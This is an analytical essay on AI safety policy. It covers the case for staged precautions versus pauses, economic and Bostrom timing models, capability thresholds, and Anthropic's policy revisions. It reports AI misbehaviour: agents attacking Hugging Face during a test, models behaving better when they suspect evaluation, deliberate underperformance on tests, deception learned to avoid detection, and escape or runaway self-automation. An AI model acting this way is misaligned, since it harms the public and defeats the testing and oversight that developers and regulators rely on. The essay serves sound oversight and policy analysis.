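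Some of what happened in 2026 fits this well. METR's team had not expected much acceleration at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Each sign of faster progress also has a reassuring explanation, such as OpenAI's backlog or Anthropic's late start with reasoning models. These explanations may be correct, but people in the smoky room could also have thought of plausible explanations for the smoke.

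Other events count against Yudkowsky. The attack on Hugging Face was a public warning, and it made even Kapoor and Narayanan less confident about companies' precautions. OpenAI delayed Astra's release because of a danger level it had defined in advance. So there have been alarms for specific dangers, and some people have acted on them. But Yudkowsky was writing about a general agreement that AGI is close, which still doesn't exist.

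Even when people define a warning threshold in advance, somebody must decide whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it defines as progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its securities filing in November, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

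## The argument for adding precautions in stages, and the case against it

The argument for staged precautions needs at least five premises:

1. Strict precautions now would cost more than they save.
2. Danger rises with capability, and shows itself before it causes a catastrophe.
3. After the warning, there is still time to get stricter precautions ready.
4. Precautions work better if people design them by studying more capable models.
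5. People will act when the warning comes.

The burden of strict precautions and the value of studying better models are reasons to wait, but waiting is safe only if there is a warning, enough time after it, and people willing to act on it.

### Whether slowing down in 2023 would have been a waste

Amodei wants slower progress now but thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's letter asked for a pause. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Pausing to work on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine" of information about what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

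Holden Karnofsky, a prominent advocate of if-then commitments, similarly thinks in hindsight that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point where Anthropic's original policy called for it. In his view, researchers would have lost many chances to learn about alignment, and the risk of catastrophe would hardly have changed.

The blogger Scott Alexander described a plan based on the same idea, the "surgical pause," in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023). Developers would pause just before dangerous AI exists, when a pause helps most because safety researchers have the best models to experiment on. The pause would last slightly less than the developers' lead over less careful rivals, so a two-year lead would allow a pause of almost two years.

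An early pause can reduce the time available later. Chips keep improving while training stops, so when the pause ends, companies may catch up in a sudden jump. Suppose a one-year pause today causes a jump that removes six months just before dangerous systems arrive. If late safety work is worth twice as much as early work, the pause gains nothing. If it is worth ten times as much, the net loss equals four years of early work.

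All this is persuasive about alignment research, but many precautions don't require an advanced model to study. Companies could have used extra time in 2023 to protect their weights from theft, and governments could have used it to write laws or mandate screening of DNA orders. They could also have done this without a pause. The bacteria comparison is therefore an argument against stopping AI development in 2023, but not against starting other precautions then.

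The decision also looks easier in hindsight than it was. In September 2023, Anthropic saw a real risk that the next generation of models would be capable of causing a catastrophe. That generation did not cause one, but nobody knew this when the letter appeared. Amodei also runs a company that would have lost business in a pause, but he now proposes slowing down even though it has much more business to lose.

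By his reasoning, if the models of 2023 were too simple to justify slowing down, and those of 2026 are not, then the main reason for still waiting largely no longer applies.

### Whether danger gives a warning

Some dangers increase with capability, as AISI's tests of hacking skill showed. The attack on Hugging Face was also a warning, because it came while the agents were still too weak to do much damage.

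Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject plans that depend on such warnings. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare humanity to someone sprinting towards a cliff in darkness and fog, who cannot see the edge and must decide to stop before reaching it.

They support this by comparing human and chimpanzee brains. The two are very similar, though a chimpanzee's is about a quarter of the size. Human brains have no extra part that makes people very clever, so someone looking at both would struggle to tell which species would walk on the moon. AI may have similar thresholds, and developers cannot predict a new model's specific abilities before running it. Yudkowsky and Soares think one threshold could be the ability to automate all AI research. A system might cross it quietly inside a laboratory,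 with no smaller accident beforehand.

Developers can give a model tasks and watch what it does, as well as look at its "brain". Testing early humans this way would also have helped, but only up to a point, because a test of how well they made stone tools would not have predicted a moon landing.

Not knowing where the danger threshold lies is a good reason for a large safety buffer. It is less clearly a reason to stop today, because that depends on whether the next model could plausibly cross the threshold. If no evidence can show where the threshold is, it also can't show when it would be safe to resume development after a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept this and propose a treaty of unlimited duration.

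Their objection is hardest to answer for runaway automation, where the first serious sign might appear at the same time as the loss of control. It matters less for biological weapons, because a model might be able to help with an attack months before anyone obtains the materials and carries one out. Testers can use that time to discover what the model can do.

### Whether precautions can be ready in time

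Even a clear warning is useless if the response takes too long. *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) discusses the work that people leave until powerful AGI is nearly or already here. Byrnes thinks some of this work has to wait, since nobody can check the code of a system that doesn't exist yet. But he argues against putting off other work just because researchers will know more later.

Researchers working later will know more, but Byrnes expects them to be in a severe rush, because someone less careful may deploy a dangerous system first. Hiring won't make up for the lack of time, because ten times as many people cannot do most things ten times as fast, and newcomers need training. Working out what the problem is may take years, and persuading everyone else may take years more. Supporting tools also have to be repeatedly built, tested and fixed.

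His other point challenges the value of waiting for better models. A researcher may be able to reproduce a failure on demand and still not know how to fix it. Training a deceptive model to stop deceiving people might only teach it to avoid getting caught. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning had a similar effect. The right fix might also be to scrap the whole design and start again, which is unlikely in the middle of a race.

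More capable models may also be poor guides to their successors. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of AISI, expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. He told Reed (2026) that he thought the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. Studying today's models is much better than studying the models of 2023, but if Irving is right about the phase shift, it could still miss the problems that matter most.

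A reader of Byrnes's essay replied that AI may do much of the safety research itself. Suppose three companies have the best models and one of them uses its models for safety research. About a third of the automated research then goes to safety. If five less careful companies catch up, the share falls to an eighth. It might therefore be better for the final stage to begin early, while careful companies still have a large share of the best models. The reader acknowledged that the argument depends on AI being able to do the difficult parts of safety research before it is dangerous.

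Some precautions are much quicker to add. OpenAI changed its monitoring of agents within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, using methods it already had. The change came too late for the attack but in time for the next model. It would have been much harder if OpenAI had first needed to invent a way to read agents' reasoning.

Byrnes does not object to doing some of the work now and some at the end. A sensible way to divide it is by lead time. Basic research and work on secure computer systems should start early, while detailed testing of a particular model has to wait until that model exists.

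### Whether people will act

In 1980 the sociologist David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, it is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. As *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes him, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then people have built their businesses and habits around it, and they resist changes.

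Staged precautions are partly an attempt to escape this dilemma. A company decides what it will do before it has the dangerous model, and ties the decision to evidence it doesn't have yet. But it still has to keep the promise later, when doing so could disappoint more customers and investors.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, compares the dilemma with about 40 years of experience, mostly in environmental protection and safety. Efforts to control risks often caught up with the technology. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before governments made them cleaner, but the pollution came from known substances through processes scientists understood. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to analyse, so engineers built in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle.

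Control was slower when scientists discovered a new way for something to cause harm, as when they found that chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer. Companies already depended on those chemicals, and their arguments against regulation became mixed with real scientific doubt. The article also lists artificial intelligence among technologies that are hard to control because they are varied and poorly defined.

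Fishing is another discouraging example. Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters argued that people overfish even when laws exist to prevent it. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fishery can spare, and political pressure favours the more optimistic estimates. Similar pressure could favour the more optimistic interpretation when a company must decide whether an ambiguous test result means its model has crossed a threshold.

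Stopping early has also worked before. In the 1970s, biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, while they assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. They knew very little about the risk, but control was easy because they were a small community that depended heavily on public money. Frontier AI companies are also few, but they have private money and compete with each other.

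For AI, the record so far is mixed. OpenAI delayed Astra's release, but companies have revised some of their earlier promises. Karnofsky thinks testing models and adding matching safeguards has changed companies' behaviour considerably. But he also thinks political will to slow AI down has fallen well short of what many people hoped, and that some of the original hopes for company safety policies now look untenable.

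People disagree about whether an early pause would make governments and the public more willing to act later. It could give governments practice and make another pause seem normal, but it could also look pointless and reduce support for the next one. The case for waiting depends on the second effect being larger, and there is little evidence either way.

### What economic models imply about gradual adoption

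In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how quickly society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage they do will grow with the technology's power. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

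A sector should switch when:

yearly gain from switching > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck

In the main example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Half of the sectors using the technology when a disaster strikes cannot switch back, and they suffer yearly damage worth one to five times their output. The best policy is to begin with the least dangerous sectors and expand slowly at first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

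It may seem odd that a better technology should spread more slowly. But when the potential damage is large, faster improvement makes a disaster worse. It also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little. Companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too soon, and a tax on its use can correct this. The best tax changes at the following yearly rate:

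growth of the technology's power − λ(1 − μ)

Here μ is the current chance that the technology is disastrous, and λ is the yearly chance of the disaster arriving if there is going to be one. In the slower example, the tax initially changes by 2.6% − 5% × 0.8 = −1.4% a year, so it falls from the start. If a disaster took 50 years to arrive on average, λ would be 2% and the tax would at first rise by 1% a year. Precautions should therefore tighten when the technology becomes more powerful faster than people gain evidence that it is safe, and relax when the evidence comes faster. This is close to a mathematical case for staged precautions, though it does not show that they should start light.

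The decades in these examples are not forecasts for AI. The model cannot represent explosive growth, because it requires the technology to improve more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, here 4% a year. It also covers only the use of a technology across an economy, not accidents inside the company developing it.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology's harms just by waiting, however little they use it. Gans (2024) examines the case where they learn by using it. Learning by use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it, because harms come to light sooner.

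Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning and assume that scaling up a technology is irreversible. In their model, a company has more appetite for risk than society, because it suffers less from failure or gains more from success, and it may know things that the regulator does not. They prove that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company may scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. If the company chooses to go slower than the cap allows, it has probably learned something worrying, and society would want it to slow down too.

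They also prove that, under their assumptions, this is the only policy that offers that guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later. This partly answers the worry that people will not keep their promises, but only for a regulator who continues to care about society as a whole, not one who gives in to lobbying.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 pause letter looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. However, their model has a cap in place from the beginning and lets companies go further only as the evidence allows, so it does not support leaving companies alone until a warning arrives.

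### Bostrom's calculation of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme choice, in which launching superintelligence either kills everyone or makes people live far longer. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, so waiting also leads to deaths.

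He first assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

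Waiting can make the launch safer. Suppose that the risk starts at *p* and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate *r*. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The best delay is then:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this is negative, it is best to launch at once. For a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives:

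| Fall in risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The longest delay is justified when safety progress is moderate. When progress is very slow, too many people die waiting for a small improvement, and when it is very fast, the safety work is soon finished.

Bostrom then supposes that safety work speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can study the real thing and use it to help them. This "safety windfall" lasts for weeks or months at full speed and perhaps another year at a slower pace. In his model, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His calculation supports a surgical pause, but it assumes the windfall rather than showing that one would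 occur.

He also considers pausing for as long as safety tests require. In his model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to the risk it still poses, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. Such tests are good at catching terrible systems but bad at distinguishing fairly dangerous systems from safer ones. They still improve the result, because developers can launch sooner after several passes and wait longer after several failures.

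Many people will object to accepting a 19% chance of extinction to save people now alive. Bostrom counts only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for later work. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that this view is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse overall. If future generations count, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a delay of decades.

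*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) also found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. This is a problem for any plan in which a few company leaders decide when to launch, since they may gain more than everyone else from launching early.

Pausing at the last moment also has a practical problem. In Bostrom's calculation, all the danger comes at launch, so the system is safe to study beforehand. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A system strong enough to provide the safety windfall might also be strong enough to escape while researchers study it.

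### When the first mistake cannot be undone

Much of the case for adding precautions gradually depends on people surviving their mistakes and correcting them. A fatal error affects the results above in different ways:

- The history of regulation catching up stops being reassuring. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts that pattern as a success only where nature does not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly.
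- Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption fails. In their model, a disaster harms only the sectors using the technology. If use in one sector could destroy everything, adopting it in that sector alone would carry the full risk for a fraction of the benefit.
- Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit could still help, but only if the regulator has a rough idea of how harm grows with scale. Nobody can learn where the cliff is by going over it, so the cap would have to stop short of any plausible edge.
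- Bostrom's calculation survives, because he assumes a fatal error from the start. What it needs is a reasonable estimate of the risk and of how quickly safety work reduces it, and neither exists.

The argument for staged precautions is therefore strongest for ordinary cyberattacks. Testers can measure models' improvement at hacking, smaller attacks usually come before larger ones, and defenders can repair most of the damage. The main weakness is that open models catch up quickly. Precautions against releasing a dangerous model's weights also have to be in place before the release.

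The argument is weaker for biological weapons. Tests can give a warning, but the first successful attack could start a pandemic. People should not wait for evidence from real attacks, especially when measures such as screening DNA orders cost little compared with the harm they could prevent.

The argument for staging is weakest for runaway automation of AI research and for a superhuman system that escapes control. The warning may be ambiguous or come too late, the time left to respond may shrink as AI speeds up research, and the company that has to act may be the one with the most to gain from continuing. For these dangers, it matters much less whether a pause in 2023 would have been wasteful than whether people can get a warning, prepare and act before the first fatal mistake. At least some strict precautions, such as limits on how far AI may automate its own development, would have to be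 in place before anyone is sure they are needed.

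## Capability thresholds that trigger precautions

One way to make sure people act in time is to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stricter precautions become due. An if-then commitment is a promise to take those precautions if a model reaches the threshold. AI companies have used such commitments since 2023 and have found it much easier to write a threshold than to tell whether a model has crossed it.

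### From threat to safeguard

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. It has five steps:

1. Threat. A model takes the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so many more people could make them.
2. Capability. The commitment covers any model that could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
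3. Test. The developer checks how close a model is to that level.
4. Safeguard. The developer may release such a model only where determined users would reliably fail to get this advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights.
5. If the safeguard is not ready. The developer must not release the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

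The hard part is testing whether a model would help a beginner make a weapon. Ideally, researchers would ask talented beginners to make a real one, some with the model and some without, but nobody could allow that. They can use a harmless microbe instead, as Hong and colleagues did in 2025, though such trials are slow and expensive. Karnofsky also suggests having human experts play the part of a future model by advising beginners over chat. Testers can see from the transcripts where beginners get stuck, and later check whether a real model answers the same questions as well as the experts did.

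Most tests are simpler and have a model answer written questions about biology or chemistry, which is easier than guiding someone through the work. A model that does badly is unlikely to be much use as an adviser, but a good score doesn't show that a model would be useful.

### The safety buffer

The safety buffer, the margin between the level that raises the alarm and the dangerous level, must cover whatever progress happens before the next test, plus any that happens while the developer finishes the safeguards:

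buffer > growth between tests × growth while safeguards are being finished

Anthropic's first policy measured growth in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Tripling both computing power and the efficiency of training methods, for example, multiplies effective compute by nine. The policy required Anthropic to test at every fourfold increase, or every three months, and to keep a sixfold buffer.

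In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alarm level in one test, and its effective compute grows fourfold before the next. It then has two thirds of the effective compute at which it would be dangerous, so it would reach that level after growing by another factor of 1.5. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, that leaves a little over two months to finish the safeguards. If progress doubles in speed, to 81-fold a year, it leaves about one month. With only a threefold buffer between the alarm level and the dangerous level, the model could pass the dangerous level before anyone tested it again.

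In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its methods could not predict abilities that precisely, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and run others without some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

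The company then replaced the sixfold figure with a requirement for informal estimates of how models would improve. It also allowed six months between full rounds of testing, because the three-month schedule had led to rushed work. Both changes accurately reflected the state of the science, but a longer interval requires a larger buffer, and outsiders can no longer check whether the company has one. At 81-fold growth a year, six months would bring ninefold growth, which exceeds the old sixfold buffer.

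### Thresholds at three companies

The table compares the thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). Anthropic's version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Companies revise these documents often, so details of the two older ones may have changed.

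| Danger | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon. Separately, replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: enables experts to develop highly dangerous new ones, or makes a threat without human help | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add severe harm |
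| Cybersecurity | None | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this alone against many hardened critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm |
| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Speeds up AI progress substantially, or could replace any team of AI researchers at Google at similar cost |

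The biology thresholds are fairly similar. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of basic training. Its threshold for new weapons covers help that would let a team cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19 without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic measures that help against what people could do with only the AI of 2023, and OpenAI similarly uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. With a fixed baseline, companies can't excuse their own models by pointing to each other's.

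Anthropic and OpenAI set very different thresholds for AI research. A threefold speedup in progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall short of the speed specified in OpenAI's Critical threshold.

Cybersecurity is the largest gap in Anthropic's policy. Earlier versions listed cyber operations as an ability under assessment, but version 3.0 removed them without explanation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, suggests that the company may now think cyberattacks are unlikely to be catastrophic. Mowshowitz understands that argument but still finds the omission odd, and it is, because current models have come closest to dangerous ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's cyber threshold led it to delay Astra, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold that would trigger a similar delay.

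### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic's policy has changed since its first version, which defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards modelled on biosafety levels. Models at the time fell under ASL-2, and ASL-3 was the next level up.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Describes ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and leaves higher levels mostly undefined. Promises a pause if safeguards are not ready |
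| 2.0 | October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research. A model's ability to survive and spread by itself now leads to more tests, and no longer to stricter safeguards automatically |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and splits the research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders |
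| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrites the policy and drops the general promise to pause |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Clarify and then narrow the research threshold, and revise the one for new biological weapons |

The early versions of the policy changed what Anthropic did. The company activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and Karnofsky believes that it would not have made its models as resistant to misuse without a very similar policy. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

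### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping the existing ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do, such as securing model weights against hackers working for powerful states. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

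Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. They apply once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past its research threshold:

- If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

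Neither promise applies when a close rival is careless. Anthropic may still pause in that case, and says it would strongly consider doing so whenever a pause would make its models safer. This situation worried the company most. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic gave three other reasons. Its models had come close to some thresholds without clearly crossing them, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. The US government had shown little interest in safety rules. The strictest security might also be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organisation, describes its highest security level as "currently not possible".

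Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the old promise had begun to distort the company's judgement. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the upper thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect the weights against states by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as drastically. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he doubted it would have persuaded anyone else to slow down. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

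He wanted these policies to push companies to work harder on safeguards, to test practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He also argues that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. In his experience, people work hardest toward goals that are ambitious but achievable. Stopping ordinary users from getting weapons advice was such a goal, but protecting model weights from states was so daunting that people hardly knew where to start.

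Version 3.0 therefore introduced a public roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic grades itself on the roadmap goals. If the company wants to proceed partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and the trust that oversees it must approve the report.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came round to it. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used an escape clause, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last. Version 2.0 did contain an escape clause, which let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. They had also doubted that the company would ever pause. But they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken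 their own promises. They would have liked more binding commitments that put little burden on the company, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before the release of very capable models.

The strongest criticism is in a reply to Karnofsky's post. The critic says that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and asked to be held to its thresholds. According to the critic, employees often dismissed or insulted people who pointed out that Anthropic could revise the policy. The critic had also told employees that security against state hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it.

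Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He argues that the text always allowed revisions, and that a promise made in ignorance can commit a company to the wrong action. That is a good argument for promising less in the first place, but a weak answer to people who trusted Anthropic because of what its employees told them. The promise mattered to outsiders mainly because they expected Anthropic to keep it even when doing so became burdensome. They now have reason to wonder whether Anthropic would keep the two remaining promises under similar pressure.

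### A threshold that was hard to read

Anthropic's attempts to measure automated AI research show how much can depend on a threshold's wording. Until February 2026, a model reached the lower of the company's two research thresholds if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher there. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. As a precaution, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

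Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both thresholds with one, close to the old upper threshold. A model would cross it by compressing two years of AI progress into one, measured at the 2018 to 2024 rate. Readers asked whether this meant twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers, which are very different because researchers who work twice as fast do not necessarily make discoveries twice as fast. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant twice the progress. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold to meet the threshold.

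By July, Anthropic had also considered a case in which progress stays at its usual pace only because AI makes up for a slowdown in everything else. AI would then be doing much of the work of discovery, but Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend is no sign of that. This is defensible, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without ever reaching the threshold.

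In May, the outside reviewer METR found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In August, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

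Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. Eight days later, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Anthropic had just said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible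 because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about where the company's research is going.

A forecast is a sensible basis for such a decision, because benchmarks describe research that has already happened and a company that waits for them will act late. But Zinner points out that outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic has not said which models it expects, or how much and when progress will speed up.

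The declaration supports both sides of the argument about version 3.0. Karnofsky had predicted that assessing risks honestly would be easier once crossing a threshold no longer forced a pause, and within nine months Anthropic reported that it had met its most serious threshold. His critic could answer that the old policy would have required the company to slow down at roughly this point. Under the new policy, Anthropic plans to keep central records of its AI development, search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and work on stronger security. It was still "evaluating the implications" when it made the announcement.

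### Why passing a test settles so little

In 2023, companies mostly argued that their models were safe because the models lacked dangerous capabilities. These inability arguments are attractive because they do not depend on safeguards. A model that lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon is harmless in this respect even if someone steals it.

Arguments that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous become weaker as models improve, because the tests that support them become too easy. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before it is tested. A dangerous model passes a written biology test 98% of the time, and a harmless one passes 10% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops below 1%. A few years later, harmless models have also become good at biology and pass 95% of the time. If a model passes now, the chance that it is dangerous is still about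 20%, so the developer learns almost nothing from the test.

This is roughly what happened to Anthropic in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either, and Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". It activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out the danger, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was real. Laboratory trials could provide better evidence, but more capable models are available by the time a trial is finished.

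The same thing is happening in AI research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning models are now too good for the tests to distinguish between them.

Harder tests can restore, for a while, the argument that a model is safe because it cannot cause serious harm. AISI did this in cybersecurity by building a harder test network, Zero Energy, but newer models soon beat it too. A developer without a harder test must rely on its safeguards, or on evidence that the model would not try to cause harm. Anthropic expects this shift. Under its policy, the case that models pose little risk of sabotage may at first rest heavily on what they cannot do, but will later need monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how models tend to behave.

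Evidence about a model's behaviour can mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that a model took more covert actions when they changed its written reasoning to make it less aware of being tested, and fewer when they made it more aware.

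A model can appear safer from one version to the next only because it suspects tests more often. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not suspect a test and 1% of the time when it does. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 2.8%. If the next version suspects a test in 95% of test runs, the measured rate falls by almost half, to about 1.5%. But the model still misbehaves 10% of the time in real use, where it does not suspect a test.

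This could explain part of the improvement that AISI saw in newer Claude models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which would directly undermine an inability argument. For a threshold to work, developers need a way to check that models behave in tests as they do elsewhere, for example by monitoring them in ordinary use.

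### Whether thresholds move when models reach them

Some critics think that companies will always find a reason to revise a threshold once a model gets close. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, proposes a remedy. Companies should act as though they had written their commitments several years ago, and do whatever they would have promised then. In 2020, the post suggests, people might have agreed to pause if an AI did any of the following:

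- behaved in ways that looked deceptive or misaligned, or pretended to be aligned
- broke out of containment in a toy example
- showed some ability to act as an agent

Models have since done all of these things, or nearly so. The post therefore calls for companies to pause until safety researchers agree on the right precautions and companies have put them in place. It argues that companies should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, so whether models have definitely met each condition does not matter much.

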